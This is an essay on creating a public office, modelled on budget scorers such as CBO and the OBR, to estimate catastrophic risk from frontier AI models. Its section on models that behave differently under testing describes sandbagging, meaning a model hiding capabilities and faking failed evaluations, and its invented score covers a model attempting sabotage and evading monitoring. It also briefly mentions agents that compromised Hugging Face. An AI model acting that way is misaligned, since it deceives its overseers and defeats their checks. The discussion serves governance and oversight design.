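Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a foundation whose main backers have invested in Anthropic.

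Another objection is METR's small size. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has about 268, and legislators still wait months for some of its estimates. Finally, Gyges points out that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its regulator, Anthropic could end METR's access.

Under Anthropic's standards of independence, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would ease the staffing problem and make a friendly verdict from any one of them less important.

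Close ties can also bring expertise. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He knows how Anthropic works, but he will now be part of an organisation that judges his former colleagues. Fiscal offices face the same trade-off between expertise and independence when they hire from finance ministries.

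METR's published criticism is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have written the May or October reviews. But METR agreed with the overall grade in both, as it had in the pilot, and outsiders will find that repeated agreement as hard to interpret as the OBR's long record of certifying costings. The objection about consent is stronger, because METR could lose its access after one damaging report however independent its motives were.

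### What the law requires

American states have mostly let the public read what developers choose to disclose, whereas Parliament gave the OBR a right to government information. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for new models. It does not require a probability for those risks or a second estimate from anyone else.

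Illinois adds an audit requirement. An audit of this kind checks whether a company has done what it promised, so a developer can pass without anyone quantifying the risk. It would catch a company that skipped its own tests, but it wouldn't determine whether a risk the company rated "low" should have been rated "moderate".

California and Connecticut have also turned to independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under such a scheme, the state approves private assessors, who then judge whether a system meets a standard. This is closer to product safety certification than to fiscal scoring, and it does not require an official estimate of catastrophic risk.

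The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months, so developers could no longer refuse them. It would not create a public office that publishes its own probability estimates, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Anthropic has drafted a rival version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the leaked draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

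Two government institutions, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test what models can do themselves, often before release. They have generally relied on agreements with developers to get access. Their findings cover particular abilities and safeguards, and neither has a duty to estimate the overall probability of catastrophe or to re-estimate a developer's grade.

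The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It could use these powers to make its own estimate of a model's risk, but the law doesn't require it to make or publish one. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can answer in words such as "moderate".

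## Where the comparison with AI risk breaks down

A public office that replaced words such as "moderate" with its own estimate would face problems that budget scorers don't have. Most are manageable. The two worst are that there is no record of AI catastrophes to check an estimate against, and that an AI model may behave differently when tested.

### No track record

CBO learns every year how much revenue the government collected, so it can report that its projections for the coming year miss by about 5 per cent on average. An office that put the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would probably see no catastrophe for decades if it were right, and quite likely none even if the true chance were 1 in 100.

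Let p be the chance that one developer causes a catastrophe in one year. If developer-years are independent, the chance that n of them all pass quietly is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make the quiet record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest p that survives is the one where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

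| Developer-years without a catastrophe | Highest annual chance not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If five developers work for ten years without causing the predicted harm, those 50 developer-years show only that each developer's annual chance of causing it is below about 6 per cent. The same five would need 6,000 years without harm to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Even these figures are optimistic, because developers train similar models in similar ways and may all share a flaw, and a year without harm from old models is little evidence about new ones.

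An office could still check parts of its estimate, such as how often safeguards miss a dangerous request, without waiting for a disaster. But good results on the parts would not prove that the total is right. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, while some AI harms could be irreversible. This severely weakens the comparison, because fiscal offices can publish their errors and an AI office could not do so for its most important figure.

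### Weaker theory and data

The OBR can estimate how much revenue an increase in fuel duty will bring in because it knows how much fuel drivers buy and how they have responded to past price changes. Nobody has comparable measurements of how a new AI model changes the chance of a biological attack.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts of frontier AI can't list everything that might go wrong, which is a worse problem than a shortage of data. Without a full list of outcomes, probabilities lose much of their meaning. By contrast, a drug regulator knows what liver damage is, even without knowing how often a new drug will cause it.

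The paper's remedy comes from insurance. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then independently estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. In the simplest version of the model:

expected annual loss = expected number of events a year × average loss per event

A scenario that would cause $1 trillion in damage, and that underwriters expect once in 500 years, would add $2 billion to the expected annual loss. Each round of the exercise brings in events that nobody had considered before. An analyst who counted only past events would put the expected loss from AI catastrophes at zero.

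The underwriters would still rely on judgement, and their total would omit whatever the writers failed to imagine. Developers give the underwriters little to start from. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This difference seriously weakens the comparison today, but it should shrink as researchers collect evidence. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs.

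### No common unit

A fiscal scoring office can add the cost of child benefit to the cost of rail safety because both are measured in dollars. AI risks have no ready-made common unit. Before anyone can add up the risks of an epidemic, a long blackout and an AI model that escapes its operators' control, somebody has to define a catastrophe and decide how to compare one with another.

Legislators have solved a similar problem for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares insurers' losses from large attacks. The House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) reprints the law's definition of terrorism, which requires the Treasury secretary to certify that an act was violent or dangerous, was meant to coerce the public or the government, and caused more than $5 million in insured losses. Courts cannot review the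 secretary's decision.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act's definition of terrorism is workable but leaves gaps. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2025 that cyberterrorism might not readily qualify, partly because many cyberattacks are not violent or dangerous in the sense the law requires. A definition of an AI catastrophe would also have gaps. For example, if terrorists used a chatbot for one step of a plan, someone would have to decide whether the attack counted. This is a moderate problem, because an arbitrary threshold is good enough for scoring as long as the office applies the same one to every developer.

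### Private firms, new models and dangerous details

The OBR has a legal right to the government's files, while METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it. This is mostly a difference in the law rather than a basic difference between governments and companies. The Treasury requires insurers, which are also private firms with trade secrets, to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Carpenter and colleagues reprint a scenario from the Treasury's 2024 request, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. Large insurers had to estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims. Congress could give an AI office a similar power, so in principle this difference does little to weaken the comparison.

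The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. METR published its first review of Anthropic's August 2026 report more than three months after the report's cut-off date for models. Evidence also goes out of date. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which a language model made little appreciable difference to teams planning a biological attack, which is very weak evidence about models two years newer. Tests also become less useful as models improve. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that the strongest models score too close to the top for the tests to measure them.

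Fiscal scorers also assess things that keep changing. While Congress rewrote the 2025 reconciliation act, CBO kept one cut-off date for some of its data so that members could compare versions. An AI office could date its scores in the same way and redo them for each major model. The need to redo them moderately weakens the comparison, because the office would need enough staff to keep repeating work that a budget scorer does once per bill.

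Some reasons for a score would be dangerous to publish. If a model makes one step in producing a pathogen much easier, naming that step would help anyone who wanted to try it. The office could still publish its estimate and let a few cleared outsiders check the reasons, much as METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage. But the secrecy would moderately reduce public trust, because the public would see fewer of the reasons and the office would have no track record to make up for that.

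### Models that behave differently when tested

Taxpayers react to taxes, and drafters write bills to suit the scoring conventions, but the tax records stay the same whoever examines them. Stelling and colleagues warn that an AI system, by contrast, might conceal dangerous capabilities during an evaluation, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Terrorists also adapt to the defences they face, but insurers don't base premiums on tests of the terrorists themselves.

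A test can still show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a model that fails may be either unable to do the task or deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can look for signs of underperformance by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, but a capable enough model might behave consistently in both. This is a serious problem because failed tests are the evidence a developer most needs to support a low score, and a deceptive model could fake them.

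### How CBO scores terrorism insurance

At least one fiscal office, CBO, has been scoring rare disasters for about twenty years. Insurance Journal (2006) reported its estimate that a two-year extension of the terrorism insurance programme would cost $1.5 billion over ten years.

The programme exists because insurers could not price terrorism risk themselves. The attacks of September 2001 cost them about $45 billion. According to the House Financial Services Committee, they then realised they lacked the data to model terrorism reliably, and many raised premiums sharply or stopped covering it. Congress therefore promised to pay part of the losses from any large attack. The government charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

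CBO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014), its estimate for a seven-year extension, warns that there is "no reliable way to predict" the insured damage in any given year. CBO calculated an expected value instead, an average of all the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

1. CBO consulted insurers' actuaries and reviewed the models that insurers use to set premiums. These models combine possible targets, the damage from attacks of different sizes and the frequency of attacks. With so few attacks to learn from, many of the inputs are expert opinion, informed by failed plots.
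2. From these it estimated an average insured loss of $2.1 billion a year. About $650 million of that came from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks.
3. It excluded losses too small to trigger federal payments, below $100 million, and losses above the programme's limit of $100 billion.
4. It subtracted each insurer's deductible, equal to 20 per cent of certain premiums from the year before, and the insurers' share of the remaining losses, which would rise from 15 to 20 per cent.

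That left the government paying an average of $570 million a year, or $4.0 billion over the seven years. For example, suppose an attack causes $10 billion of losses and the insurers' deductibles come to $2 billion. The government pays 80 per cent of the other $8 billion, or $6.4 billion. If such an attack has a 1 per cent chance each year, it adds $64 million to the annual expected cost.

CBO expected the surcharges to recover the full $4.0 billion, after allowing for the other taxes they would reduce. But it scored the bill as cutting deficits by $460 million, because that much of the payments would come after the ten-year window. CBO staff have pointed out that a small net figure reveals little. Beider and Torregrosa (2020), in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, write that the programme saves money on an expected-value basis while the government bears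 the risk of catastrophic losses. The saving also depends on a future Congress being willing to collect the surcharges after an attack.

The estimates have had consequences despite their uncertainty. In 2007 CBO found that a Senate bill to extend the programme would add $5.1 billion to deficits over ten years. The Royal Gazette reported that this could cause problems for the bill's supporters, because budget rules required Congress to offset the cost. The estimates have also changed over time. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* says that the office's estimates of expected losses had fallen since 2007, in line with those of some commercial modellers.

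Nobody can say whether any of these figures was right. The programme had still never received a claim by June 2026, when the Congressional Record (2026) printed CBO's estimate for the latest extension. CBO expected it to raise spending and revenue by several billion dollars each and to reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. (Both chambers have since passed extensions, but Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reported in September that they still differed on key thresholds.)

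Almost 24 years without a large attack is weak evidence about CBO's estimate. Suppose the entire $2.1 billion came from a 1-in-20 annual chance of a $42 billion attack, roughly the scale of 2001. There would still be a 29 per cent chance of no such attack in 24 years. If the annual chance were 1 in 200, making the expected cost a tenth as large, the chance of no attack would be 89 per cent. The record is therefore only about three times as likely under the lower figure.

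So a respected scorer can publish the expected cost of a disaster even when it can't check the estimate, and Congress will use the figure. But CBO had two advantages that an AI office would lack. State regulators generally require insurers to base their terrorism premiums on a widely accepted model, which gave CBO a starting point. CBO was also estimating payments that the law caps at $100 billion per attack, so the worst outcomes could not dominate the average. Losses from an AI catastrophe have no cap, so a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of $100 trillion in damage would add $10 billion a year to the expected loss. Most of the estimate could then depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

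### How the OBR treats pandemics and cyberattacks

The OBR usually asks what a disaster would cost if it happened. It began publishing fiscal risk reports in 2017 and has combined them with its long-term projections since 2022, according to its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025).

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had not studied a pandemic before Covid arrived, although the government's National Risk Register had put one at the top of its list in 2015. The OBR's *Fiscal risks report* (2021) acknowledges that exploring the consequences beforehand would have been valuable. It argues that forecasters should examine possible shocks even when their nature, timing and size are uncertain. The report covered the pandemic, climate change and the cost of government debt, and estimated that Covid could leave spending pressures of £10 billion a year. The following year the OBR modelled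 a new variant that escaped the vaccines.

The OBR's work on cyberattacks shows how such an analysis can develop. It first added them to its register of risks without estimating their cost, according to OBR's *Box sets » Fiscal risks report*. In 2022 it estimated that an attack that brought down the electricity grid might reduce growth by 1.6 percentage points, as BNN Bloomberg's *UK would tip into recession without Russian energy, OBR says* reports. By July 2025 it had estimated that an attack on critical national infrastructure could temporarily raise borrowing by 1.1 per cent of national output, according to Newswav's *UK finances in vulnerable position after reversed spending cuts, says OBR*. That is about £35 billion at today's prices, more than twice the Chancellor's headroom in October 2026.

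Ministers have to respond to these scenarios, which show how bad an event could be. The Chancellor answered the 2021 report in a formal letter, the *Government response to the 2021 Fiscal Risks Report*. But ministers can't work out how much to spend on prevention from a scenario without a probability. If an attack that would cost £35 billion has a 1-in-10 chance of happening each year, preventing it is worth up to £3.5 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, preventing it is worth up to £35 million a year.

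The OBR does give a probability for more common shocks. Its *Overview of the Fiscal risks report* puts the chance of a financial crisis in any five-year period at around one in four, or between 5 and 6 per cent a year. Financial crises have happened often enough, in enough countries, for forecasters to count them. Labels for rarer events can mislead. In BBC News' *Public finances vulnerable to shocks after Covid, says watchdog*, Richard Hughes remarks that governments had faced two "once-in-a-century" shocks in two decades. If there were only one kind of shock, with a 1 per cent chance each year, the chance of two or more in 20 years would be 2 per cent. With five independent kinds, each with that same yearly chance, it would be 26 per cent. If an AI office scored each danger separately and called each one very unlikely, readers could underestimate the chance that any of them happens.

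### Would a number mislead?

Some people who accept all of this would still prefer risks to be described in words instead of numbers. A probability looks like a measurement even if it is mostly judgement, and its caveats tend to disappear as people repeat it. In 2007 CBO estimated that a House bill to expand terrorism insurance would cost $8.4 billion over ten years, with larger costs later. The Consumer Federation of America's *CBO Estimate Finds Terrorism Insurance Expansion Would Cost Taxpayers Tens of Billions* (2007) put the conclusion in its headline without mentioning there that the figure was an average over many possible futures, including some with no attack. An AI developer could similarly advertise a favourable figure, such as a "1 in 10,000" risk, that nobody could have tested.

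Carpenter and colleagues' argument about unlisted harms supports the same conclusion. If an office can estimate only the scenarios it has thought of, its total may omit the one that matters most, and a reader who sees "0.3 per cent" will not think to ask what is missing.

The case for numbers is that words involve just as much guesswork, but the guesswork behind words is harder to see and challenge. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An explicit limit would let outsiders see when a company relaxed it. Two experts who both call a risk "low" can also seem to agree when they don't, and they have no reason to check whether they mean the same thing. When CBO lowered its estimate of terrorism losses, readers could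 see the change, which would have been hidden if it had written "low" both times.

The objection to false precision is much stronger against a single figure, such as 0.3 per cent, than against a range. An office could put a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and explain that most of the gap came from a dispute over whether the model was hiding its abilities. It would then be admitting more ignorance than an office that called the risk "low".

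## What an AI risk scoring office would need

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for an office that would score AI risk the way the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) scores bills. Several authors have designed parts of one, and the practices of fiscal offices suggest how to fill the gaps.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) comes closest. It proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the chance of specific disasters up to 12 months ahead, and a high enough figure would pause frontier development until the figure fell. These would be real re-estimates. But Abaluck doesn't say who would choose the agency's head, what would protect its budget, or whether the public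 would see the figures.

Other authors have addressed those missing parts or the estimates themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that having to weigh risks against benefits can distort an estimate, and proposes keeping a project's risk estimators apart from its risk managers. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create an Energy Department programme to collect data on the likelihood of harmful AI incidents. Developers would have to give the programme information, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms for outside evaluators who work inside a developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification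 Organizations* explains how a levy could pay for evaluations.

| Part of the design | Published for AI | Inferred from fiscal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Forecasts of specific disasters (Abaluck) | Publication beside the developer's own figure |
| Access | Employee-like access (Charnock and colleagues) | A permanent legal right to data and explanations |
| Money | A compulsory levy (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*) | A budget that lasts several years |
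| Leadership | Fixed terms, with removal only by fellow members (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Legislators' consent to appointment and dismissal, and a deputy who can act |
| Conventions | Rules for specifying a forecast (Abaluck) | A fixed baseline and a running total across releases |

### Where to put the office

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models, is the obvious executive agency for the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but describes how little protection it has. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. If CAISI scored risk claims, the administration could keep even excellent scores from the public.

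An office of Congress would be harder for a president to silence, as CBO's record suggests, but it would have less power. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not let the comptroller general determine automatic spending cuts, because the task was an executive one and Congress could remove him. A congressional office could therefore publish a score but probably could not order a developer to stop. It would also need a regular place in Congress's procedures, which the Office of Technology Assessment lacked when Congress closed it.

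The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the AI Security Institute a technical body independent of ministers. It opposes making the institute a regulator because that would threaten its status as a trusted source of technical expertise. Parliament could also give one of its committees a veto over the appointment and dismissal of the institute's leaders, like the veto the Treasury Committee has over the OBR's forecasters.

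American legislators have pursued licensed private assessors, or independent verification organizations (IVOs), further than any other option. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI blueprint, Khan (2026) questions whether they are needed at the frontier. Governments usually certify private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. She thinks government assessors could be faster to set up and harder for the companies to influence.

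An independent foundation could start without a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues outline one with five to seven members, serving three-year terms, who would judge developers' answers about who controls their AI. It would dissolve if nobody took part within two years. A foundation that scored models could see only what developers agreed to show it, as is the case for METR now.

For the United States, a congressional office looks like the best of these options, with IVOs supplying some of the test results. It would not need the president's approval to publish, and Congress could give it a legal right to data, which no foundation has.

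### Protection, money and access

Canada's experience suggests that the head of the office should serve a single term, so that nobody softens a score to win reappointment, and that a deputy should take over automatically if the post falls vacant. Removing the head should require stated grounds and the agreement of both chambers.

If politicians set the office's budget each year, they can punish it for an unwelcome figure. A levy on developers avoids this, but if developers choose whom they pay, they could look for a lenient evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* therefore proposes compulsory fees, paid into a fund whose administrator assigns the evaluators.

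Rosenbacke and colleagues would cap each contributor's share of the funding at 20 per cent. The cap is workable because their levy also falls on investors. If only five developers paid, each would have to contribute exactly a fifth, and the office would be short of money as soon as one went bankrupt.

The office would also need a right to explanations as well as files, as the OBR has. Besides employee-like access, Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators anything they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. Two early assessments show why the terms matter:

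- In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several unknown weaknesses.
- That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had compromised Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

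*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that an arbitrator settle disputes over access between a developer and its evaluators. Evaluators could also return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a developer could not get a good result by withholding unfavorable data.

An AI office could not publish quite as freely as the OBR, because some details would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. A law could go further and bar developers from redacting the score or any of the numbers multiplied to reach it.

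### What a score would trigger

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

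Khan objects that such a rule binds developers least when the evaluator is most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. After the extension, the office could allow the release but list the model publicly as unscored, much as the OBR reports when it could not certify a costing. An underfunded office then couldn't hold up releases indefinitely, and customers and insurers would know that nobody had checked the developer's figure.

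Stronger triggers are possible. Abaluck would pause development above some threshold, which he does not specify. His one example is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within a year, which he thinks would demand immediate action. According to Khan, Anthropic has proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

The European "comply or explain" rule is a more realistic start than a forced pause, which would need a score that courts and rival developers trusted. A new office would not have one yet. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a developer whose score exceeded a set level would have to either reduce the risk or explain publicly why it disagreed. Governments can explain themselves after a budget is published, but an explanation is no use after a catastrophe, so the developer should have to give it before release.

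### What it would cost

A well-funded CAISI would cost roughly as much as CBO:

| | Annual cost | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, 2027 request | $76.3 million | 285 employees and about 1,050 cost estimates |
| CAISI, 2026 | About $15 million | Tests of models, mostly by agreement with developers |
| Limited CAISI (Institute for Progress) | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
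| Fully equipped CAISI (Institute for Progress) | $84 million | All the AI readiness tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan |
| Enlarged CAISI (Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*) | $67–155 million | 80–150 technical staff, research and emergency advice to the president |

The Federation of American Scientists adds $155–275 million in setup costs for its version. Part of this would pay for computers secure enough to protect a developer's most valuable models from theft by foreign governments. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises would need less of this equipment.

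A scoring office could be smaller than a fully equipped CAISI because it would not have to set standards or do general research. Suppose each score takes eight analysts three months, or two person-years. Forty analysts could then produce 20 scores a year, enough to cover four major models from each of five developers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000. Forty analysts would therefore cost $14 million a year, or $700,000 per score, roughly ten times what CBO spends per estimate even when CBO's entire budget is counted.

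The three months are a guess, and checking developers' estimates might take less time than starting from scratch. Douglas Elmendorf told the UK Parliament that CBO, which makes most of its own estimates, has more than five times as many staff as the OBR, though he also mentioned that the countries differ in size.

Staffing the office may be harder than funding it. Jackson and colleagues think that AI risk modelling must combine five fields, including safety engineering, cybersecurity and the statistics of cause and effect. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers. Khan accepts that an evaluator will have to hire them, and wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before they can return to a developer.

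### Draft conventions

A score needs a definition that leaves the developer little room to choose its own. One possibility is:

score = chance of a catastrophe within 12 months if the developer goes ahead − the chance if it does not

Abaluck would make every forecast specify the developer's action, the harm and its severity, the deadline, the places covered, and the part the AI has to play in causing the harm. A scoring office could build on his list:

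| Convention | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Harm threshold | One figure for events that kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and another for events that kill at least 1 million |
| Time horizon | 12 months, plus a five-year figure if anyone can download the model |
| Baseline | Models already public when scoring starts, but no unreleased models from rivals |
| Deployments | Public release, use inside the company, versions adapted by customers, and theft of the model |
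| Cause | The catastrophe would not have happened without the model, or the model contributed substantially |
| Range | Lowest and highest plausible figures, with the main reason for the gap |
| Total | The sum of the separate risks |

The office should never publish a probability without its threshold, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of 50 deaths is a very different claim from a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a draft bill from Anthropic that uses the 50-death threshold, and Abaluck uses the million-death threshold in an example.

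The five-year figure is needed because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Without it, developers could benefit from a score that leaves out later harms, just as the CLASS insurance programme benefited from a ten-year CBO total that left out its later costs.

Developers would probably fight hardest over the baseline against which risk is measured. A company could argue that a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, so its own release adds almost no risk. If every developer argued this, every model could score close to zero while the danger to the public rose. The Senate did something similar in 2025 by adopting a baseline that made renewing tax cuts look free.

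Abaluck suggests that the headline might show only the largest single risk, but that would hide how several small risks add up. If several of the listed dangers might occur together, adding their probabilities can overstate the chance that at least one occurs, but it cannot understate that chance.

Some evidence may be too thin to support a useful probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) promotes other ways of handling uncertainty and notes that analysts need not always ask for a probability. When the office's highest and lowest figures are too far apart to be useful, it could use these methods or report "insufficient evidence".

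### An invented score

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model throughout its own research. It claims that the chance of the model deliberately causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The office gets the evidence behind each number and questions the staff who produced it.

| | Developer | Office | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model attempts serious sabotage in a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | Tests and company records support it |
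| Chance that an attempt would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it | 0.01 | 0.01 | The model cannot reach the most dangerous systems |
| Chance that monitoring fails to stop the attempt | 0.01 | 0.1 | The developer ran too few tests |
| Annual risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | |

The developer staged 30 attempts at sabotage, and its monitoring caught every one. That is a good result, but it only rules out miss rates above roughly 10 per cent. Supporting the developer's figure of 1 per cent would take about 300 tests without a miss.

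The office publishes 1 in 10,000 as its score, with the developer's 1 in 100,000 as the low end of the range. It explains that the whole difference comes from the monitoring tests. The higher figure is deliberately cautious, and the true risk may be lower. But the developer now knows what would change the score and can run another 270 tests.

The office should also check that the staged attempts were difficult enough. A model capable of causing a catastrophe may be better than average at avoiding detection, so a high catch rate on easy attempts would be weak evidence of the catch rate for such a model.

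### Splitting a release

Suppose a developer must explain itself publicly whenever a release scores above 2 in 10,000. A planned model would score 4 in 10,000, so the developer releases it in four stages that each add 1 in 10,000. If each version is included in the baseline for the next, no release reaches the limit.

| Release | Score against the previous version | Score against the last fully reviewed model |
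|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Third | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Fourth | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |

The remedy, shown in the last column, is for the office to exclude from the baseline everything the developer has released since its last full review. The third stage would then trigger the public explanation. Small updates could still go ahead after a quick check. OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions, so that companies can keep improving their models gradually.

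American pay-as-you-go law uses a running total for the same purpose, but Congress has repeatedly reset it to zero. Only the scoring office should be able to reset a developer's total, and only after a full review.

If the deadline ended in automatic release, a developer could also exploit it by submitting six models in one week and waiting for the office to run out of time. The office could prevent this by starting the review period for only one model per developer at a time.

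### The case for IVOs or no office at all

A sceptic could accept all these safeguards and still think the office would do harm. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, states the basic objection in its title. The essay points out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion.

An official estimate could make matters worse, because people would trust a guess more if it came from a public office. Any bad assumption the office made would also affect every developer's score, just as an error in the Dutch fiscal office's models can carry into several party manifestos.

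IVOs avoid some of these problems. They can answer narrower questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all of its AI agents. If several IVOs use different methods, a mistake by one does less damage. They can also pay staff more than the government does, and no president can dismiss all their directors at once.

This is a strong case for having IVOs and for distrusting any single total, but a much weaker one against a public office that examines the numbers behind a total. In the invented example, 30 tests are too few to support a miss rate of 1 per cent, whether or not anyone believes the final estimate of 1 in 10,000. An IVO might notice the same flaw, but it would not normally have to publish how much that changed the risk. Without either an IVO or a public office, the public would have only the developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

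### What a first pilot could test

A one-year pilot with two or three willing developers could test whether the office does the preparatory work for its estimates well, although no pilot could show whether 1 in 10,000 was the right probability for a catastrophe.

The scorers could forecast events that happen often enough to test their accuracy. Abaluck suggests the release dates of models, the test results of unreleased ones and security incidents short of disaster. If the scorers gave 50 such events a 20 per cent chance each, about ten should happen. Outsiders without access to the companies should forecast the same events. If they did just as well, the access would not be worth granting, at least for forecasts of this kind. Some forecasters could be AI models. In June 2026, Abaluck found that these were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than the best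 humans.

The pilot could also plant mistakes in some of the files, such as a safety test that was never run on the final version of a model, and count how many the scorers caught. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends hiding simulated cases like these in evaluators' ordinary work, so that the evaluators don't know when they are being tested. The office would record how many hours each score took, how long it waited for data and how often a redaction hid something important.

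Finally, two teams should score the same model without seeing each other's work. If their totals came within a factor of about three, the office could reasonably start publishing them. If the totals differed by a factor of 100, it should publish its findings on the separate numbers but no total.
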